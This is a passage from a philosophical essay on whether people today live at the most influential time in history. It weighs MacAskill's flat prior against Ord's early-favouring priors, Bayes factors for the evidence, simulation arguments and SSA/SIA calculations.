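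Kiely answered that we should not leave short futures out of the discussion so easily. Perhaps humanity faces one great challenge soon, after which it will either flourish for billions of years or die out. People who fail the challenge will have lived in a small population, even though they could have made it vast.

This is a good answer, and it also exposes a problem with the conditional prior. Suppose there may be a danger this century that you could help to reduce, and that humanity would have an even chance of getting through it to a vast future. If humanity did get through, you would be one of the most influential people in history. If MacAskill's prior puts the chance that the danger is real and a vast future follows at about one in a million trillion, then the chance that the danger is real can be only about twice that. Anyone who adopts his prior must therefore begin almost certain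 either that there is no such danger or that humanity would not survive it.

Ord raised a more general form of this objection in the same forum discussion. He said the method "proves too much", because it implies that extinction or any other irreversible turning point in the next century is almost impossible. He compared this reasoning with that of the presumptuous philosopher, who thinks he can settle a question in physics without doing the experiment. MacAskill can avoid the objection only by giving up the assumption that, in a vast future, every person is equally likely to be among the most influential.

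### A prior that favours early times

Ord considers that assumption the main mistake. He argues that when a range of possibilities extends indefinitely in one direction, the prior should diminish in that direction rather than stay flat up to an arbitrary end point.

MacAskill also has a reason specific to turning points, which is that some decisive events can happen only once. If one happens in a given century, it can't happen in a later one. Examples are extinction and *lock-in*, in which some group gains permanent control over the future, so that its values prevail from then on. He connects lock-in mainly with Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expect the first AI system far more intelligent than humans to determine everything that follows.

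Suppose the chance of such an event is 1 percent in every century until it happens. The chance that it comes in the first century is then 1 percent. For the hundredth century the chance is only 0.37 percent, because the event will probably have happened already, and for the thousandth it is about 1 in 2.3 million. The event is therefore more likely to come in an early century than a late one, even though the risk in each century is the same if it hasn't happened yet.

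In reality we don't know the chance per century. *Laplace's rule of succession* deals with this by treating every value between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely at first, and then updating on each century that passes without the event. After n such centuries, the chance that the event happens in the next one is:

1/(n + 2)

Ord prefers the *Jeffreys prior*, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to values close to 0 and 100 percent. It gives:

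0.5/(n + 1)

| Centuries without the event | Chance in the next century, Laplace | Chance in the next century, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 2,000 | 0.050% (1 in 2,002) | 0.025% (1 in 4,002) |

The last row corresponds to the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Both figures are far higher than one in a million, but still too low to justify expecting a turning point soon.

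Ord's proposal gives much higher figures because he measures history in lifetimes instead of centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history instead of a two-thousandth. This raises the chance of a first decisive event in the next century to about 5 percent under Laplace's rule and 2.5 percent under Jeffreys's. His estimate of a twentieth is rough. If we instead use 117 billion births so far and 13.5 billion in the next century, the chances rise to about 10 percent and 5 percent.

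When we applied Gott's rule to births, we also got 10 percent, as the chance of extinction within a century. Ord acknowledges the connection. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that no decisive event has happened by the time history is k times its current length is about 1/k. This is Gott's rule with "decisive event" in place of "extinction", so the same doubts apply, including whether ignorance justifies this prior over another. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance is one divided by the square root of k, so the event could easily be much further off.

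Ord describes his prior as giving the same chance to centuries 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. This is true only if the chance for each period assumes that the event has not happened earlier. Under Laplace's rule, each of those chances is about 90 percent. At the start of history, however, the rule would have given a 91 percent chance to the first ten centuries, 8 percent to the next ninety and less than 1 percent to the nine hundred after those. It therefore favours early times much more than Ord's description suggests.

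### MacAskill's objections

Laplace's rule so strongly favors early times that it gave humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event. MacAskill objected that Ord's prior would have made it very likely that the most influential people were in the past. Ord agreed that this "reflects poorly on the prior", but did not think it ruled the prior out.

The objection is weaker if we count births. If every 13.5 billion births counts as one period, fewer than nine periods have passed. The chance of no event so far is then about 10 percent, so an uneventful past is not very surprising. The size of the periods heavily affects this chance but hardly changes the forecast for the next century.

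It also affects what someone should believe if she is unsure which prior to use. Ord suggested that a modest credence in his prior would be enough to defeat MacAskill's argument. If she gives his prior 10 percent credence, and it implies a 5 percent chance of a decisive event in the next century, as Ord calculated, then her overall chance is at least 0.5 percent. MacAskill replied that she should first lower her credence in Ord's prior because the past has been uneventful. If the alternative is that such events practically never happen, 2,000 quiet centuries reduce that credence from 10 percent to about 1 in 18,000. If she counts in periods of 13.5 billion births instead, it falls only to about 1 percent. Ord accepted that mixing the priors this way would weaken the effect he had described and might eliminate it.

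The choice of starting point raises a similar problem. MacAskill asks whether we should start counting from the origin of mammals, *Homo sapiens*, civilisation or the information age. Ord answers that this matters much less if we count people rather than centuries, because populations were so small for so long. The Population Reference Bureau's figures support him. On Laplace's rule, starting in 1 CE instead of 190,000 BCE makes a decisive event in the next century about 90 times more probable if we count centuries, but only 1.7 times if we count births.

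Another objection is that the rule gives absurd answers about other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to give herself a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. The rule's probabilities also fail to add up to one. If exactly three people will ever live, their chances of being the most influential add up to only 3/4, although one of them must be.

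Ord replied that he would not use the rule for arbitrary superlatives when the total population is known. He would use it when the population is very uncertain, or when an event happening at one time prevents it from happening later. This also accounts for the missing quarter. A decisive event is not guaranteed, and the quarter is the chance that none happens in any of the three lifetimes.

MacAskill also worries, though less firmly, about applying the rule separately to each kind of lock-in, such as the permanent victory of fascist, Kantian or utilitarian values. Each kind would get the same probability, and there are so many kinds that some lock-in this century would be almost certain. Ord accepted that we need to adjust the rule by asking how long each kind of event would take to become as likely as not. That seems right, but it requires some knowledge of the events, so the result no longer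 comes from ignorance alone.

MacAskill noted that he and Ord are estimating different things. Ord's rule concerns when a certain kind of event first occurs, while MacAskill's prior concerns when influence is greatest. Another participant in the discussion illustrated the difference with names. The first year with anyone named Steve probably comes early, but the year with the most Steves could come at almost any time.

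A decisive event this century would not necessarily make us influential either, because nobody alive may be able to affect how it turns out. If the event is extinction, we are the most influential of the people remaining only because nobody comes after us, a case that MacAskill set aside in his reply to Kiely. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a decisive event that people now alive can affect, and humanity has an even chance of reaching a vast future through it. Then there is a 2.5 percent chance that a vast future follows and that people now living are among the most influential in it. Parfit had this possibility in mind, and MacAskill's prior makes it almost impossible.

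Ord compared choosing a prior to choosing axioms, and he did not claim that his was the correct one. His main point was that MacAskill's conclusion holds only for people firmly committed to a flat prior. MacAskill was sympathetic to a model in which people early in history are more likely to be influential, but he thought Ord's went too far.

### We already know that we are early

We know roughly how many people were born before us, so we don't have to judge our influence as if we might be living at any point in a vast history. If a trillion trillion people will live, we are among the first ten-trillionth of them, and a flat prior over everyone seems to leave this out.

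MacAskill could answer that knowing our position makes no difference by itself. If early people are no more likely to be influential than late ones, then a person with a birth rank of 117 billion has the same one in a million trillion chance as anyone else. Our position matters only if influence is concentrated near the beginning. We can measure this concentration with the probability q from the previous section, applied here to people: the chance that, in a vast future, the million most influential people are all among the first 117 billion. For someone who knows she is one of those 117 billion, but knows nothing else about when influence peaks, the chance of being in the top million is about:

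q × 1 million / 117 billion = q/117,000

| How influence is distributed in a future of a trillion trillion people | q | Chance of being in the top million |
|---|---|---|
| No connection with birth rank | practically zero | 1 in a million trillion |
| 1% chance that the top million come this early | 1% | about 1 in 12 million |
| 10% chance | 10% | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| Certain to come this early | 100% | 1 in 117,000 |

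The formula does not apply exactly to the first row, MacAskill's prior, because if influence is unrelated to birth rank, the million most influential people will be scattered throughout history. In the other rows, the size of the future does not matter. A 1 percent chance that influence is concentrated this early raises the prior by a factor of about 85 billion, so a flat prior is reasonable only for someone who is almost certain there is no such concentration.

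Having more people after you is a weak reason to expect such a concentration. MacAskill observes that the first person ever to live has only twice as many lives ahead of her as the person in the middle. Ord's point about events that can happen only once is a much better reason. So is the point researcher Carl Shulman made in the forum discussion, that each person in a small population controls a larger share of all resources. Shulman added that early times have this advantage only if people can already do something that lasts, which is why the Stone Age may not have been the most influential time.

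One critic of Ord's comment thought it illegitimate to rely on our being early. The critic argued that if living at the most influential time would be an extraordinary coincidence, so would living at the very beginning of a vast history. Either we have been very lucky, or the future is short and so we are not really early, or early people don't have unusual influence.

But the first coincidence, our earliness, is the subject of the Doomsday argument. We have to account for it when we decide how probable a vast future is, using SSA with or without SIA. MacAskill's question comes after that, since his prior takes the size of the future as given. Counting our earliness again as a reason to doubt our influence would repeat the mistake in Mogensen's importance argument. Once we have assumed a vast future and know our birth rank, the only question left is how likely people with such a rank are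 to be influential.

In reply, MacAskill agreed with Ord that we are clearly distinctive in being so early and so few, and that his flat prior would lose most of its effect if we gave any weight to models in which those features matter. He prefers to treat them as evidence that moves us away from the prior, and says the choice makes little difference. That is true as long as we count them only once, either in the prior or as evidence. But if we count them as evidence, the figure of one in a million trillion applies to someone who doesn't know when she lives, which isn't true of any of us.

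### Is influence still growing?

MacAskill also makes an inductive argument, which he says counts against our being the most influential people, whatever our prior. People's influence has increased over time, mainly because their knowledge has grown. We should expect knowledge to keep growing, so people in the future, to whom we could pass our money, will probably be more influential than we are.

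MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery and torture, and could not have known how long humanity might last. We would surely prefer that she leave her money to us rather than spend it on her own idea of the long-term good. He thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of someone in 1970, when nobody had yet developed the idea of a nuclear winter and population ethics was not a serious field. Shulman disputes the recent part of this trend. He thinks one more altruist could have done more around 1960 than today to reduce the risks from AI and engineered diseases, because scientists had already described both dangers and hardly anyone was working on them.

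Mogensen points out that this argument conflicts with MacAskill's other argument. If influence has been rising, people alive now are the most influential so far. But at least 100 billion people have already lived, so SSA gives a prior of at most 1 in 100,000 that we are among the million most influential of them. MacAskill accepts that we are more influential than earlier people without the overwhelming evidence that such a low prior would seem to require.

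Mogensen mainly criticizes how MacAskill distinguishes spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he counts shaping the values of one's time, for instance through religious institutions, as direct spending. The reason for this difference is unclear. MacAskill cannot define investment in the natural way, as using resources now for the sake of results much later, because everything people do for the long-term future would then be investment, and there would be no choice between spending and waiting.

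Even with a clear definition, the trend that MacAskill describes is not the one that matters for his decision. Suppose that the good people could do by spending directly has always risen over time, but that they could always have done just as much good by investing. In that case, Mogensen says, past experience supports the conclusion that spending and investing are equally good today. It would be a mistake to conclude that we should save our money because direct spending has come to achieve more.

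## If a vast future makes our position improbable, which belief should give way?

Three beliefs are hard to hold at the same time: that a vast number of people will live after us, that we live at the turning point of history, and that our evidence for both is sound. Only a tiny share of the people in a vast history can live at its turning point, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we did.

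We could give up any one of these beliefs. If the future is short, we may be as powerful as we seem, but then so are a large share of all the people who ever live. If we are not at the turning point, the future can still be vast and the dangers of this century real, but people at some other time will have more influence, or nobody will have much. If our evidence is unsound, we have misjudged our own time, or we don't live when and where we think we do.

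Ord avoids the choice by using a prior that favours early turning points, which makes the three beliefs less improbable together. MacAskill keeps the flat prior and discounts the evidence.

### How strong would the evidence have to be?

If a hundred trillion people are still to come, MacAskill's prior for being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. He compares this with a barely statistically significant result in a medical trial, which under reasonable assumptions has a Bayes factor of about 3. On the usual scale, a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments that we live at a turning point would therefore have to be about 3 million times stronger than the trial's evidence. MacAskill doubts that they are even much stronger, because they are informal, mostly concern events that haven't happened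 yet, and had received little outside scrutiny when he wrote.

A barely significant trial is a low standard for these arguments. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests an upper limit on how strong they could be. Suppose people at the real turning point would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and people in only one of the past hundred centuries had such evidence without living at the turning point. The chance of having that evidence at any other time is then 1 in 100, so seeming to live at the turning point has a Bayes factor of 100.

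MacAskill considers one century in a hundred a conservative figure, so he treats 100 as a maximum. The early Christians, the leaders of the Reformation and the people who fought the world wars could all have thought they lived at the turning point. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged his king to conquer the rival states, telling him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages."

The table shows how a Bayes factor of 100 would change several prior probabilities. The last row comes from a forum post, *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, and concerns whether altruists should spend their money in the current 20-year period, assuming that one such period in the next 1,000 years is the right time.

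| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Posterior after a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | about 10^17 | 1 in 10,000 trillion |
| Among the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million | 1 in a million |
| In the most influential century (MacAskill's 2019 figure) | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
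| In the best 20 years of the next 1,000 for spending | 1 in 50 | about 5 | 67% |

MacAskill's posterior for the third claim was between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said this range felt "very made-up and very unstable". A factor of 100 gives the lower end. The last row applies to someone deciding whether to spend money now or within the next thousand years, and fairly ordinary evidence would be enough in that case.

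The limit of 100 applies to the vague evidence that one's own time *seems* pivotal. Our evidence is more specific. Li Si feared an alliance of rival lords, but he knew of no weapon that might kill everyone. If we count only centuries in which people knew of such a weapon, there were no false alarms before the twentieth. But even a perfect record over 100 centuries could not show that false alarms are much rarer than 1 in 100. To justify a Bayes factor in the millions, we would have to argue from our understanding of technology and politics that we are very unlikely to be wrong. A vast future might also contain many later centuries whose inhabitants had terrible weapons and thought their own time was pivotal.

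### Unlikely claims and "fishy" ones

People often rightly believe very improbable things. If you deal out a shuffled pack of cards, the chance of getting that exact sequence is about 1 in 10^68, yet you don't doubt that you are looking at it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit from two to ace, you should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack.

Both sequences were equally improbable if the pack was shuffled. MacAskill, following the philosopher Paul Horwich, says the difference is that perfect order has another plausible explanation, which is that the pack was never shuffled. Even if you had initially put the chance of that at one in a billion, it would now be about 10^59 times more probable than a fair shuffle. A particular jumbled sequence has no comparable explanation. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable *and* some reasonably plausible alternative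 would explain why it seems true.

MacAskill finds the claim that we live at the turning point fishy because we may have reached it by reasoning badly. Someone who worked out that hers was the 1,047th most influential century would have no similar reason for suspicion. He describes two biases that could make any period seem decisive to the people living in it. First, the events around us are more vivid than those of the distant past or future. Second, people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, among whom he includes himself and Parfit, may look for arguments that the danger is high. He adds that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technologies such as trains and bicycles. He admits that these examples are only anecdotes, and they leave out any dangers that people underestimated.

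The comparison with cards may support a different conclusion from his. When you see the ordered pack, you doubt that someone shuffled it rather than doubting your eyes. The equivalent assumption in MacAskill's argument is the flat prior, which treats influence as if it were distributed at random over the whole of history. *Some initial thoughts* lists rejecting that prior among the possible replies, much as Ord did when he said that the method "proves too much".

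We therefore have to compare how likely it is that we are reasoning badly with how likely it is that influence is concentrated early in history. Suppose you give 10 percent credence to a model in which this century has a 10 percent chance of being the most influential, and otherwise accept the flat prior. Your overall prior is then about 1 percent. If false alarms happen in one century in 100, seeming to live at the turning point has a Bayes factor of 100, which raises that 1 percent to about 50 percent. The 10 percent figures are only examples, but MacAskill's conclusion requires giving such models far less than 10 percent credence, and the biases he describes do not justify a credence that low.

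### Is such strong evidence rare?

We often meet evidence with a Bayes factor above the 10 million MacAskill asks for, even though that figure sounds extraordinary. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Before he speaks, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at most about 1 to 1,000,000. Afterwards, he guesses, the listener would happily bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence. So his statement had a Bayes factor of about 20 million.

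Other statements are very weak evidence. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply, gives the example of its author saying "no" when asked if he is evil. This hardly changes the odds, because evil people would say it too. Xu's statement of his name is strong evidence because people with other names almost never claim to be Mark Xu.

We can see which case is closer to ours by extending an example that Marcello Herreshoff gives in the discussion of Xu's post. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged licence in the name of a randomly chosen victim, you can never be more than 99.9 percent sure that a licence is genuine, however carefully you examine it. Among a billion people, about 1,000 are really called Mark Xu, while only about one of the million thieves has chosen that name. Seeing a licence in that name therefore raises the probability that its holder is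 really called Mark Xu from one in a million to 99.9 percent, even though one person in 1,000 is lying.

Suppose instead that every thief uses the *same* name, and that one person in a million really has it. Among a billion people there are still about 1,000 genuine holders of that name, but now there are also a million impostors. The overall rate of fraud has not changed, but because every fraudulent licence now carries that name, a licence in that name is genuine only about once in 1,000 times.

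If people's mistakes about their place in history went in every direction, few people would wrongly conclude that they lived at the turning point. But if people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time, as MacAskill suspects, many would make that same mistake, like thieves who all choose the same name. So everyday examples of strong evidence show that a very low prior can be overcome, but they don't show that our evidence about history is strong.

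Several weaker arguments might add up to a strong one. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 5, would have a combined factor of almost 10 million. But Satvik Beri, commenting on Xu's post, warns that people become overconfident when they combine many small pieces of evidence and ignore the correlations between them. If a single bias has a 1 percent chance of making all ten arguments seem convincing even when we do not live at the turning point, their combined Bayes factor cannot exceed 100.

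Today's fast economic growth is some evidence that we live at an unusually influential time, and this evidence depends little on how important our time feels to us. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year, which cannot last. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of even 2 percent growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times the present world economy. He says that if there is a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should think it at least 10 percent likely that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

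In a history of a billion years, the prior for a given period of 10,000 years is 1 in 100,000. Raising it to 10 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000, so MacAskill accepts a very large update from a simple economic fact. He accepts it because he finds it plausible that influence tends to accompany rapid technological change, since a society that invents things faster is more likely to discover the decisive technology.

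But fast growth doesn't favour this century over the next few. If we spread the 10 percent evenly over 100 centuries, each gets 0.1 percent. MacAskill adds that rapid change may even reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future, because it makes long-term plans less reliable.

### Could we be almost powerless?

Mogensen prefers to give up the belief that we can affect the long run. The next few centuries could be as dangerous as they seem, and a vast future could depend on them, even if we can't change the outcome. Our efforts might come to nothing because institutions are slow and social networks are complex. He compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid that will wipe them out.

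This would undermine his argument that our importance counts against a vast future. If we are nearly powerless, we are no more important than most people in a vast future would be, so our level of importance is about as probable in a vast future as in a short one. It would also satisfy MacAskill, since people who cannot affect a decisive period are not influential by his definition. Mogensen leans towards this response but says he does not know if it is right.

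To be no more important than someone who could save 1,000 lives, you would have to have almost no power over existential risk. At Bostrom's rate of 100 million lives for each millionth of a percentage point of risk, you could change it by at most one part in ten trillion. If all 8 billion people alive had that much power and their efforts added up, humanity could change its own chance of survival by less than 0.1 percentage points.

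Most people might have almost no power over the risk, but the leader of a country with nuclear weapons could surely change it by more than one part in ten trillion, if only by starting a war. That power counts as importance too, so Mogensen's response may work for you and me but is much harder for such a leader to accept.

A further difficulty is that importance in Mogensen's sense depends on a person's evidence. Suppose you think there is a 99 percent chance that you are powerless and a 1 percent chance that you can reduce the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. On Bostrom's figures, your best action is still worth a million lives in expectation, 1,000 times as much as saving 1,000 people. To count as unimportant, you would have to put the chance of having that much power below 1 in 100,000. The world's complexity is a good reason to doubt our influence, but not to be 99.999 percent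 certain that we have none.

We also need this response less if the turning point always comes early in history, because our importance then adds nothing to the evidence from our location.

### Could we be in a simulation?

Perhaps our evidence is more radically misleading because we are simulated. Bostrom has argued that if civilisations often acquire enormous computing power and use more than a minute fraction of it to simulate people like us, simulated people like us greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom put the probability that we are simulated at around 20 percent. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation expectation*, argues on different grounds that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. But he denies that discovering many simulations, or running them ourselves, would necessarily make this more probable.

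In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill suggests that seeming to live at the most influential time makes it more likely that we are in a simulation. Our descendants would probably simulate that time more often than others, just as historians today study the Industrial Revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia. Many people would then seem to live at the most influential time, and almost all of them would be simulated.

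If we are living in a simulation, our own future is probably short, and preventing our extinction would matter much less, because whoever runs the simulation might start another one. MacAskill is reluctant to rely on this simulation argument and left it out of his 2020 paper. If something is wrong with our evidence, he thinks it more likely that some of the arguments about present dangers are not very good.

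*How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) works out how much simulations would reduce the importance of the far future. It begins with Robin Hanson's proposal that the more people a scenario would put in your power, the less probable it should be that you have that power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called this a "leverage penalty", objected that it could make you reject any claim about enormous influence, however much evidence you had. The same worry applies to MacAskill's flat prior.

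Simulations provide a reason for the penalty. A civilisation large enough to give one person power over an enormous number of others could also create an enormous number of simulated people who wrongly believed they had such power. Evidence of great influence might then deserve little trust, because so many deceived people could share it. This explanation is an improvement on simply declaring great influence improbable.

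Tomasik compares the value of acting for the far future with the value of helping people and animals now. He assumes that most simulations are short, since the resources for one long simulation could run many short ones. Actions for the far future then matter only if we are on a real Earth, whereas helping others now matters in a simulation too. His formula is:

far-future value / short-term value = T × D / (E/N + F)

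E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two, and N is the amount that an average civilisation about to colonise space will go on to create. F is the fraction of N that consists of simulations of planets at our stage. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience than a present one, and D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the distant future.

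Tomasik sets T at 10,000 and D at 1 in 1,000, and thinks E/N may be below 10^-30. If so, and if nobody runs such simulations (F = 0), acting for the far future would be at least 10^31 times as valuable as helping now. If F is one in a million, as he guesses, it would be only about 10 million times as valuable. Once N is very large, increasing it further barely changes this figure, because a larger future also contains proportionally more simulations.

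These figures are very uncertain. Tomasik says that F could be close to 100 percent or below 10^-15, and at 10^-15 the ratio would be 10^16. A more basic problem is that the simulation hypothesis weakens some of its own evidence. Our evidence that advanced civilisations could simulate people comes from what we have learned about physics and computers, but if we are in a simulation, the universe outside it may not resemble the one we have studied.

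The simulation response still includes a vast future, since a large civilisation must exist somewhere to run the simulations. But that future would belong to the simulators, and our own history could end whenever the program stopped.

### Comparing the three possibilities

We can see which belief should give way by using Bayes' theorem to compare three hypotheses. In the first, the future is short and we live at a real turning point. In the second, the future is vast and we live at its turning point, so all three of our beliefs are true. In the third, the future is vast but we only *seem* to live at its turning point, because we are biased, powerless or simulated.

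The inputs are illustrative. The short future contains 100 billion people, and each vast future contains 100 trillion. The evidence is that one's own time seems pivotal. The share of people with that evidence is 10 percent in the short future, 0.01 percent in the vast future with a real turning point, and 1 percent in the vast future with false alarms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), these shares are the likelihoods. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also multiplies each future's prior by the total number of people in that future.

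| Hypothesis | Share with our evidence | Equal priors, SSA | Priors of 1%, 50% and 49%, SSA | Equal priors, SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short future, pivotal | 10% | about 91% | about 17% | about 1% |
| Vast future, pivotal | 0.01% | about 0.1% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Vast future, only seemingly pivotal | 1% | about 9% | about 82% | about 98% |

Under SSA with equal priors, we should give up the belief in a vast future. If the prior for a short future is only 1 percent, we should instead doubt that we are at the turning point. The likelihoods are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the priors. When we add SIA, false alarms become the most probable explanation even with equal priors, because a trillion people have our evidence under that hypothesis, compared with 10 billion under either of the others.

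In all three columns, the hypothesis that everything is as it seems has a probability of 1 percent or less. This is weaker support for MacAskill than it seems, because the calculation leaves out our knowledge that we are among the first 100 billion or so people. Most of the trillion people with false alarms would live much later.

Suppose the turning point in a vast future always comes within the first 100 billion births, and false alarms are spread evenly through history. We can then count only the early people who seem to live at a turning point. With equal priors, this gives the following results.

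| Hypothesis | Early people with our evidence | SSA | SSA and SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short future, pivotal | 10 billion | 99.9% | about 48% |
| Vast future, pivotal | 10 billion | 0.1% | about 48% |
| Vast future, only seemingly pivotal | 1 billion | 0.01% | about 5% |

Under SSA alone, our early position now makes a short future almost certain, as in the Doomsday argument. With SIA, false alarms go from the most probable explanation to the least probable. If the priors are instead 1, 50 and 49 percent, SIA gives posteriors of about 89 percent for a vast future with a real turning point, 9 percent for false alarms and 2 percent for a short future.

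These results depend on when turning points and false alarms occur. If the turning point in a vast future had only a 1 percent chance of coming so early, the 89 percent would fall to about 8 percent, and false alarms would again be the most probable explanation, at about 77 percent. False alarms may also be more common early in history, when people have just acquired dangerous technology and don't yet know how well they can control it. If 10 billion rather than 1 billion of the first 100 billion people had false alarms, SIA with equal priors would give each hypothesis a probability of one third.
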